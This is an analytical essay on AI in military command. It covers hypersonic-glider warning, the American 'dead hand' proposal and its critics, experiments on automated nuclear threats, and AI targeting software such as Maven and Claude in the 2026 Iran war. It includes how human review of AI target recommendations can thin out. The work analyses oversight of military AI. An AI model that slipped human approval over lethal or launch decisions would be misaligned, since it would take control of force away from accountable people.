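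Software cannot make a ground radar see over the horizon. It also cannot reliably predict a turn that the glider hasn't made yet, because the attacker planned the route. Nor can it create a second kind of evidence, so a program that combines data from ten infrared satellites still relies on infrared alone. Several viewing angles would help against some errors, including a reflection like the one that fooled the Soviet system in 1983, because sunlight that glints toward one satellite will usually miss another. They would not help against false data that entered the computers after the sensors, as happened at NORAD in 1979. A different sensor, over-the-horizon radar, might supply the second kind of evidence by using the bending of radio waves to look past the horizon.

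Gliders also provide less physical evidence, which makes the kind of political judgment Petrov relied on more important. Agahi warns that AI may lack the context for that judgment. A machine assessment that arrived within seconds would also carry a risk, because it would often be the first idea leaders considered. The AI Frontiers author notes that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came from its first days.

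Gliders therefore give militaries a good reason to put AI into sensor processing, which would weaken functional separation. They give much less reason to let AI assess the attack as a whole, and almost none to let it decide on a response.

### Better sensors, dispersal and waiting

The Pentagon's main response to hypersonic gliders is to build satellites that can track them. Its Space Development Agency plans at least 300 to 500 in low orbit, and the Pentagon has already committed nearly $11 billion, according to GAO. Correll, the STRATCOM commander, told senators in March that sensors able to detect and track advanced missiles were "step one" of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense.

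That step is far from complete. The Space Development Agency lists eight tracking satellites in its first, experimental group. The first operational group will have 154 satellites, 126 to relay data and 28 to track missiles, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. By mid-October 2026, four launches had put 84 of them into orbit, all relay satellites. Hardware and software faults in the first ones had stopped launches for nine months, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following tech issues* (2026). The launch listing Next Spaceflight listed one of the tracking launches for the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

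GAO also warned that the Space Development Agency was overestimating the readiness of some critical tracking technology, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Warns of Technological and Schedule Risks in SDA Missile Tracking* (2026). The government is still buying satellites, and Space.com reported in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* that the July order brought a later group to 108 tracking satellites, all due to be ready for launch by the end of 2029. Until these satellites are in orbit, the shortage is more of sensors than of analysis, and even an excellent AI program would have little extra data to work on.

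Satellites in low orbit are also vulnerable to attack. Whiting told the senators that Russia had reportedly developed a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, though it had not put one in orbit, and that a detonation would endanger every country's satellites in low orbit. The new network might therefore be destroyed at the start of a war, however well it worked in peacetime. The existing warning satellites fly much higher, and Whiting said the United States was modernizing those too.

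Dispersal is less demanding in some respects. Bombers on alert can take off on a satellite warning alone, because their crews can turn back if the warning is false. An administration could also keep the president and the main successors apart during a crisis. Neither measure requires anyone to identify the glider's target within minutes.

The United States could also plan to ride out an attack, absorbing it and deciding afterwards how to respond. That depends mainly on submarines. Correll called the new Columbia class "our assured second-strike capability", but Senator Tim Kaine said at the same hearing that the first boat would be 12 to 16 months late. The Navy plans to cover the gap by keeping the older Ohio class in service longer, and Correll expected no loss of capability if that went well. The submarines would still need an order from someone, so spending on communications and on protecting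 those next in line to give that order would address the threat gliders actually pose better than faster analysis would. This spending would also help against submarine-launched missiles.

### India and Pakistan

Some nuclear rivals have always had less than half an hour of warning. New Delhi and Islamabad are roughly 700 km apart, and a ballistic missile on its most efficient path would cover that distance in about seven minutes. In Blair's account of the American process, officers are still assembling the conference with the president after seven minutes. A launch-on-warning procedure of that kind could not work between these two capitals, even if software made the analysis instantaneous.

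Gliders would change less here than between the United States and Russia. From 700 km away, a radar in one capital can see anything higher than about 30 to 40 km above the other, if no mountains are in the way. A ballistic missile climbs through that height soon after launch. A glider at 40 km would be in view for all or nearly all of its glide, so it could not hide below the horizon as an intercontinental glider can. It could still turn and leave the defender unsure of its target, but with so few minutes, the defender could do little even if it knew the target.

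No public account describes an automated system for launch decisions in India or Pakistan, though they should have been the first to build one if short warning were enough to push states into automation. This is only modest evidence that short warning is not enough, because outsiders know little about how either country would command its forces in a crisis, and one of them might have delegated authority to officers in advance instead. But a government with seven minutes of warning gains very little from saving one or two minutes. It gains much more from forces and leaders that could survive the first strike, because then it would not have to decide before the missile landed.

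## Whether one side's automated launch system compels rivals to build one

Short warning times haven't visibly led India or Pakistan to automate launch, but a rival's automated system might create more pressure to do so. If one side's missiles would fire back whatever happened to its leaders, the other side might think it needed the same guarantee. This argument goes further than that of most people who forecast more AI in nuclear command, since they expect humans to keep making the launch decision. Its best-known supporters are American.

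### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have both taught nuclear strategy and command in US Air Force programs. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argued that Russian and Chinese modernization was rapidly shortening the time American leaders would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They call this attack-time compression. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered all the way to its target, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low on winding routes, so radar may miss them. An attacker might first use such weapons against the command system.

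Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* gives four ways the United States could respond. It could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving ICBMs onto roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could put its own fast missiles near its rivals' borders to frighten them into arms control. Or it could build an AI-based command system. The president would decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, pick a response from the approved list and order it. Lowther and McGiffin noted that this would go well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because the machine would assess the attack and choose the response.

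Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of the four options. He had a point, because the original article calls AI "no panacea" and doesn't choose among the options. But its title mentioned the dead hand, and about five years later its authors chose that option.

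That later article, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, gives the system two modes. After the election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and select a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response already selected for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, the system would authorize that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each step that used AI, and a person would step in if they didn't.

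Part of this is sensible. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision without practice. Going through the options in peacetime would help, though it doesn't require AI.

They also say their system avoids giving AI the authority to decide. In automatic mode, that is true only in a narrow sense. The president would have decided in advance how to respond to a certain kind of attack, but software would decide whether such an attack was happening. People had to get that judgment right in the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983. Automatic mode would therefore end decisional separation while it was on.

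Requiring the algorithms to agree would prevent some errors but slow the response to some real attacks. Suppose three independent algorithms each recognize 95% of real attacks and each mistake 1% of harmless events for an attack. All three would be wrong together about only one harmless event in a million, but all three would recognize only 86% of real attacks. In nearly all the other attacks, the algorithms would disagree and people would have to step in, so the system would lose much of the speed that justified it. The algorithms wouldn't be independent if they used the same data, and false data like NORAD's in 1979 could cause all three to report an attack.

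### The replies

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, answered the first article within a month. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), he denied that Russia's new weapons had changed the balance. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could destroy a port but couldn't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska, and if it hit a submarine base, other submarines would still be at sea. He also wrote that gliders are slower than ICBMs over long distances. In Tracy and Wright's model, that is true only when the ICBM flies a flattened path, but O'Brien's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim.

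O'Brien's objection about data is harder to answer. An adversary has a strong reason to feed false information to American sensors before a crisis, and once fighting starts it may attack the satellites and networks that supply the system. Lowther and McGiffin mentioned a program that taught itself the board game Go, but admitted that nobody can practice nuclear war in the same way. O'Brien added that a Go player can see where every piece is. A dead hand that was losing its sensors would have to distinguish a conventional attack on communications from the start of a nuclear strike. If engineers made it tolerant of missing data, it might fail to respond to a real nuclear strike, but without that tolerance it might launch in response to a conventional attack and start a nuclear war.

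A program can also reflect its makers' fears. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz recount that the Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed, and it contributed to Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe war games in which some teams could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. If retaliation depended on software, an enemy would have another system to hack.

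O'Brien doesn't oppose using AI in intelligence work. In 1962, American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. With software that made such connections quickly, Kennedy's advisers, who were planning an invasion, could have learned that nuclear warheads might already be on the island.

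To protect the chain of command, O'Brien would rather have mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, as British ones do, with sealed instructions for the captain to follow if the government has been destroyed. The letter is also a decision made in advance, but a captain whose submarine is safe can spend hours or days checking whether a government still exists before opening the letter.

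### What a rival's machine changes

Lowther came closest to arguing that a state must match its rivals' systems in his reply to critics. He wrote that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders now say they will never use, because "fear and self-interest trump morality". He may be right about how frightened governments behave, but whether matching a rival serves a state's interests depends mostly on how safe its own forces are.

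A state with submarines that its rival can't find would gain very little deterrence by answering the rival's dead hand with its own. The rival's system makes the rival more certain to retaliate, which matters only if the state was thinking of attacking it. The state's submarines are as safe as before, and the rival would still suffer retaliation if it attacked. The state does face a new danger that the rival's system might fire by mistake, but no threat of retaliation can deter a malfunction.

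Building a matching system would increase the danger from a mistaken launch. If only one side has a dead hand and it fires in error, people on the other side still choose the response. They might learn over the hotline that a small launch was a mistake before they answered it with a large one. If both sides have automatic systems, either could start an exchange by mistake, and the other may respond before anyone can call.

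A state whose forces might not survive an attack has a better case for building a dead hand, which would reduce an attacker's hope of escaping retaliation. But the state is vulnerable because its rival can destroy its weapons or leaders, whether or not the rival's launch system is automated. Mobile missiles, deeper bunkers or more submarines would address that weakness directly, and they do no harm if a warning turns out to be false.

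Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a force built to absorb an attack means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. A dead hand wouldn't save most of those people, since retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight. It might destroy weapons the attacker had held back, but most of its value would come from deterring the attack. Cost is a better objection. They say that making ICBMs mobile would require radically changing a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. A poor state that couldn't afford submarines might be tempted to use software and a few sensors instead.

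### How reliable a dead hand would have to be

If the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.1% a year and automation would cut it by a tenth, automation would prevent an average of one attack every 10,000 years. A system with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching by mistake each year would then cause more wars than it prevents. This assumes that a false launch does as much harm as an attack, which is reasonable if the other side would retaliate.

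The break-even point moves with the assumptions. All the figures here are invented:

| Situation | Yearly chance of attack | Share of attacks prevented | Highest acceptable chance of a false launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure submarines | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Some doubt about survival | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Vulnerable forces, very hostile rival | 1% | 50% | 1 in 200 a year |

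The last row shows why a weak state might accept the risk. It also overstates the case for automation, because it compares a dead hand with doing nothing. If dispersing the missiles would prevent most of the attacks that a dead hand would, only the few remaining attacks should count as a benefit of the dead hand.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is very demanding. Four alarms led to American threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2.7 a year. At that rate, a dead hand could mistake no more than one such alarm in 27,000 for a real attack and stay within the limit. Modern systems may produce fewer serious alarms, but engineers would still need about 30,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95% confident that the risk was below the limit, so they would have to rely on simulations.

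Lowther and McGiffin would limit the risk of a false launch by leaving the system in manual mode most of the time. If a crisis brought a 1% chance of attack and switching to automatic cut that chance by a tenth, the switch would justify a false-launch risk of up to 1 in 1,000 during the crisis. But the system would also be most likely to go wrong in a crisis. Bombers would be dispersing, missile units would be moving and both sides might be jamming satellites, so the software would receive data unlike anything from peacetime. An adversary told that the system was on automatic might also raise its alert level, which would add to the confusing signals.

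### Automating launch to make a threat believable

A government might also automate launch to coerce another state. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an enemy's actions by itself. According to a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, a more automatic response gives an enemy less incentive to test a government's intentions in "a war of nerves". The enemy can no longer hope that a president will hesitate, because a machine would hesitate only if someone had programmed it to.

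Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All respondents first read a version in which he made no explicit nuclear threat, then one in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some respondents read that Putin would order the launch. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

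The first sample was split between the two nuclear threats. The MPs read both, in random order.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 11% without |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not statistically significant |
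| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without, not significant | Support about 9 percentage points lower with automation |

Participants in the first sample read a sentence that stressed the contrast by stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the later studies to make the test harder.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the second claim holds for the MPs. The journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), more cautiously calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The authors suggest two explanations that they didn't test. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or they may have thought that voters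 would more easily forgive them for backing down.

The nuclear threat itself also moved the MPs more than automating it did. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, an explicit nuclear threat raised the average by 0.39 points, and automating it added another 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two thirds of the combined effect without giving up control. Automation might add even less in real life, because the scenario left no doubt that the system was on. An actual government would suspect a bluff, and Russia would struggle to prove that nobody could switch the system off.

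The first public sample also thought an accidental launch was about 13 percentage points more likely with automation, though the MPs' answers showed no significant difference. Fear of an accident might even be useful to a government trying to frighten its opponent.

Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. But if the other driver then does the same, they crash. So in the Estonia scenario, NATO would gain nothing by building its own dead hand after Russia had switched one on. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that threatened states should instead declare beforehand that they won't back down.

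The experiment therefore supports a motive to automate first, not a motive to match a rival's system. Still, a government that expected its rival to use automation for blackmail might want to automate first, though it would have to make the rival believe in the system and itself accept the risk of a false launch.

### What nuclear states have done

Russia's Perimeter is the only well-documented dead hand, and it still leaves the last step to officers in a bunker. Its sensors measure radiation, ground movement and air pressure to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. According to Air University, Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that the system still works and has been improved. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI.

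The United States didn't copy Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin themselves write that only the Soviet Union pursued an automated nuclear command system. By their account, the United States instead used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders, which would have reduced the fear that led Moscow to build Perimeter. This is good evidence that rivals don't automatically match such a system, but the United States may have felt little pressure to do so during the Cold War because it knew little about Perimeter. The system became widely known in the West only in the 1990s, when relations were fairly good. Relations have since been bad for more than a decade, and American governments still haven't built one, as far as outsiders can tell.

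The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward launch on warning, with new missile silos and early-warning satellites. That would bring China closer to what the United States and Russia can already do. Launch on warning requires fast sensors and a fast decision by Chinese leaders, but a machine doesn't have to make that decision, so China could adopt it completely and still keep decisional separation.

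North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces comes closer to describing a dead hand. It requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify that a computer would order the strike, and "automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if Kim Jong Un is killed. North Korea also can't be matching its enemies, because neither the United States nor South Korea is known to have an automated launch system. It fits the case of a state with vulnerable forces much better, because it has a small arsenal and one leader to protect.

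### Where the pressure to match is stronger

A state has a much stronger reason to respond to AI that helps a rival find its missile launchers or submarines than to a rival's dead hand, because only the first makes the state's own weapons less safe.

China's purchasing shows this kind of competition. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, and others were for ways to counter American space systems. The military also wanted software to combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders choose targets. Chinese planners see such software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in their officer corps.

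Some of the requests concerned strategic decisions. One system would predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and others would gather news and social media posts to forecast unrest and political tension. VRYAN had a similar purpose. Probasco and colleagues warn that leaders who rely on AI to interpret world events may misread signals meant to calm a crisis.

The requests show what the military wants, which may differ from what it has. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. They were also unclassified and aimed at commercial firms, so a nuclear launch system would be unlikely to appear in them. The study therefore can't show whether China is building one.

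The pressure to use AI in warning depends partly on the size of the rival's arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that AI helps less against an enemy with few weapons, because there is less data to process. They expect China's arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, which would weaken that argument for the United States.

Submarines matter most for the United States. The former officials on ChinaTalk also discuss future AI that could make the oceans transparent. AI could help find submarines by picking out faint sounds or other traces from noise and comparing reports from many sensors. But a single detection soon goes out of date. After a day, a submarine moving at only five knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 150,000 square km. After a week in open ocean, the circle would be nearly as large as Australia.

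An attacker would also have to track almost all the submarines at once. Suppose eight are at sea and the attacker can locate each one 90% of the time. If its successes are independent, it will locate all eight only 43% of the time. If a new technique works equally well against every submarine of the same design, it will tend to succeed or fail against all of them together, and the figure could be much closer to 90%. Either way, the attacker would have at least a 10% chance of missing a submarine that could destroy many cities, but a leader who already expected to be attacked might accept those odds.

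Britain and France are more exposed, because each can count on having only one missile submarine at sea. An enemy that could follow that submarine could threaten most of the country's ability to retaliate. A dead hand would help little, since it can't fire missiles from a submarine that has already been sunk. To launch before losing the submarine, the government would have to act on warning, and it bought submarines to avoid that pressure. The government would do better to put a second submarine on patrol or make the first harder to find. Probasco and colleagues similarly recommend that the United States respond to Chinese sensing with deception and countermeasures.

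## How far speed has already brought AI into conventional command

Outsiders can't watch a nuclear command center adopt AI, but they have seen a conventional one use it every day in the American war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. If the desire for speed reduces human control one step at a time, as in the erosion forecast, the signs should appear first in conventional targeting.

### Which steps AI shortens

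Targeting is a cycle in which analysts find possible targets, commanders and their staffs choose which to strike and with what, crews carry out the strike, and analysts assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. Officers call the path from detection to destruction the kill chain.

The main American software for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, the program Shanahan once led. The Pentagon started that program in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that analysts were searching frame by frame, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The software now combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troops, works out which available weapons could hit a target, and gives a commander options. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 150 data sources. During the Iran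 war, officers could also query it in ordinary language through Anthropic's language model Claude.

AI saves the most time in finding and choosing targets. An Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. AI can also get warnings to aircrews sooner. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that the head of the Air Force's special operations command credited AI with cutting that delay from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

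Other parts of the process are still slow. The standard timeline for planning a day's air missions is a decades-old 72 hours. CSET's researchers think AI could shorten it, but they found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets at individual units.

### Iran

The AI Frontiers author's figure of more than 10,000 American targets in four weeks holds up. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, published running totals in several editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). They show about 6,000 targets after 13 days, more than 11,000 after 29 and more than 13,000 after 38. (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the last figure at the one-month mark, about a week too early.)

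| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 days, to March 12 | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| Next 16 days, to March 28 | About 5,000 | About 310 |
| Next 9 days, to April 6 | About 2,000 | About 220 |

The first 24 hours accounted for more than 1,000. The rate then fell by half, although the software presumably got no slower. By late March something else must have been limiting the rate, such as the supply of targets, bombs or aircraft. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

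It is also hard to tell how many of the strikes depended on AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, according to Newsmax. Cooper called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, which planners managed without Maven. If the Army corps's experience is typical, AI may have reduced the staff a campaign needs much more than it increased the number of strikes.

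Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The erosion forecast assumes that being slow puts a military at a disadvantage. This war is weak support for that premise, because the faster side hit its targets and still didn't get the result it wanted. The forecast could still be right, because militaries may chase speed whether or not it wins wars.

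Officials have said little about who approved targets. Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. In April he repeated that they were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A CENTCOM spokesman told Manson that AI did the first screening of incoming data and human analysts did the verification. These statements don't show how many officers checked each target or how long they took. Feldstein thinks the time for review was "exceedingly small".

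The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations, which have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Nine months later the Pentagon had not released its own findings, so outsiders could not tell how much each factor contributed.

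Lack of time may not have been the main problem. Militaries normally prepare the targets for a war's first day well in advance, and if this was one of them, analysts had time to notice that the building was a school. That would weaken Lin's argument that AI is less risky with preplanned targets because people have time to check its output, since they may not use that time. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies the existing process will make the same mistakes faster.

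AI could also catch some of these errors. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, targeting experts suggested automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A fair test would compare error rates with and without the software. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at early American experiments with AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose after its introduction. But harm can rise for other reasons, such as more strikes or different targets.

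### Ukraine and China

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The figure shows how cheap precise strikes have become. It includes drones that a pilot steers by remote control, so it doesn't measure how many decisions software makes, though people often cite the war as evidence of autonomous combat.

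China's military calls its program "intelligentization". According to AI Frontiers, this includes AI that helps officers attack an enemy's kill chain quickly, swarms of drones that overwhelm defenses, and attempts to influence people's minds through information and cyberattacks. One branch is building a network that combines data from units on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to create "dynamic kill networks". Chinese leaders also want AI to help them steer operations from Beijing. China and the United States are therefore buying similar software for partly different reasons. In China, faster data could leave officers in the field with fewer decisions to make.

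### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is weaker than keeping a human in the loop. A person might meet it by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

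An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals from senior officials, one before formal development and another before use in operations. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's policy chief take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

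The directive's review doesn't apply when software recommends a building and an officer sends an ordinary aircraft to bomb it, because no autonomous weapon is involved. The laws of war and the military's usual targeting procedures still apply. But Maven could influence thousands of strikes without the approvals that a single new autonomous missile would need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons", the directive's central term, means.

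In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed closing the gap. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related policies. The revisions would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including software for planning operations, developing targets, matching munitions to them and recommending attacks. The Pentagon would sort such systems by risk and set requirements for testing, override, audit and periodic review. It could keep using existing systems in the meantime.

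Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check each other's work. Clark doubts that anyone can reconstruct how an AI weighed the same considerations, so using the software may remove checks that used to happen without needing a rule.

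The Senate armed services committee's version of the defense bill would require autonomous systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee would assign testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds. Neither the House nor the Senate version was law by late July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House had passed its bill by 219 votes to 206, but senators had failed to open debate on theirs.

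Meanwhile the Pentagon has been moving the other way. In January Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in the memo that declared "speed wins". In April the military approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the text, the doctrine says that "a human initiates actions" in current practice, and predicts a shift to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Still, monitoring differs from approving, because a monitored process continues if the person does nothing.

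In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomy policy. The 90 days ended in September, apparently without a published revision. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

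### Whether review can keep pace

The House proposal sets no minimum time for checking a target. A rough calculation shows why that could matter:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing) / (targets struck × candidates reviewed for each one struck)

In its April 6 edition, CENTCOM reported a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. CENTCOM hasn't published its staffing, so the example starts with the Army corps's team of 20 and assumes 12-hour shifts with one reviewer for each target.

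| Assumptions | At 342 targets a day | At 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people who do nothing but review | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 20 people who spend a quarter of the shift on review | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The same, with three candidates for each target struck | 3.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 200 people, otherwise as in the row above | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

CENTCOM surely had more than 20 people reviewing targets, and it could have reviewed many of them before the war, so the right-hand column may be too pessimistic, and the example can't show that officers rushed. But the answer varies by a factor of about 35 depending on assumptions that outsiders can't check, so a bare assurance that humans reviewed every target is nearly uninformative. Three minutes may be plenty for a missile launcher in an open desert, but it isn't enough to find out whether a walled compound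 still belongs to the navy.

If 20 people do the work that took 2,000 in 2003, and the number of targets stays the same, staff time per target falls by 99%. That does no harm if the software took over only sorting and copying, but if the larger staff also caught mistakes while doing that work, the military has lost a check. It could put some of the saved staff back into review and still be much faster than in 2003. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises the concern that people will instead rely too much on the system.

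### From conventional to nuclear forces

Maven's history looks a lot like the erosion forecast. In nine years, it went from sorting drone footage to proposing attacks, through extensions that were each easy to defend. The military's doctrine now describes a future in which AI initiates attacks.

Disputes over military AI have led to changes in suppliers, but the military has kept using the technology. Google left the program after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, and Palantir later took its place. Around the start of the Iran war, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. He gave contractors six months to stop working with Anthropic. But Claude stayed in use during the war, and people familiar with the operations told Manson that it had become central to them. The Pentagon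 said it was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements.

This supports the forecast's account of how separation erodes. It is much weaker evidence about whether nuclear command will follow, because the restraint argument also predicts rapid adoption in conventional war. Whether nuclear command follows depends on how much it has in common with conventional command.

They share some people and equipment. CENTCOM lists B-2 and B-52 bombers among the aircraft it used against Iran, and both also carry nuclear weapons. A planner who has got used to receiving strike options in seconds may later work on nuclear plans and find a wait of two hours intolerable. Cotton already wanted to cut such a wait to a couple of minutes. Suppliers have a reason to sell the same product twice, and another section of the House bill would speed this up by aiming to put new AI models on the Pentagon's central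 platforms, at several levels of classification, within 30 days of their public release. (Shared networks are a further route.)

Nuclear planners, by contrast, have few new targets to find, and a strike needs the president's order. The biggest difference is in the consequences of error. Conventional command can tolerate some mistakes, as the Iran war shows. The Pentagon continued the campaign after Minab, and if one target in 1,000 had been wrong, there would have been about 13 such mistakes. A single comparable mistake in judging whether Russian missiles were on their way could start a nuclear war.

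The other advantage of conventional command, the chance to correct mistakes during a war, looks smaller after Minab. Lewis thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks results afterwards, and a military that doesn't check will keep a bad tool for the same reason it keeps a good one. (It may have corrected its procedures in secret.)

AI adoption in conventional command therefore predicts adoption in nuclear planning and intelligence well, because the staff, data and software overlap most there. It predicts adoption in attack warning less well, because warning relies on specialized sensors and deals with events that almost never happen. It is hardly any reason to expect automated launch. The public evidence on China is weak but consistent with this, since AI Frontiers notes that none of the unclassified requests that Probasco and colleagues studied concerned nuclear decisions.

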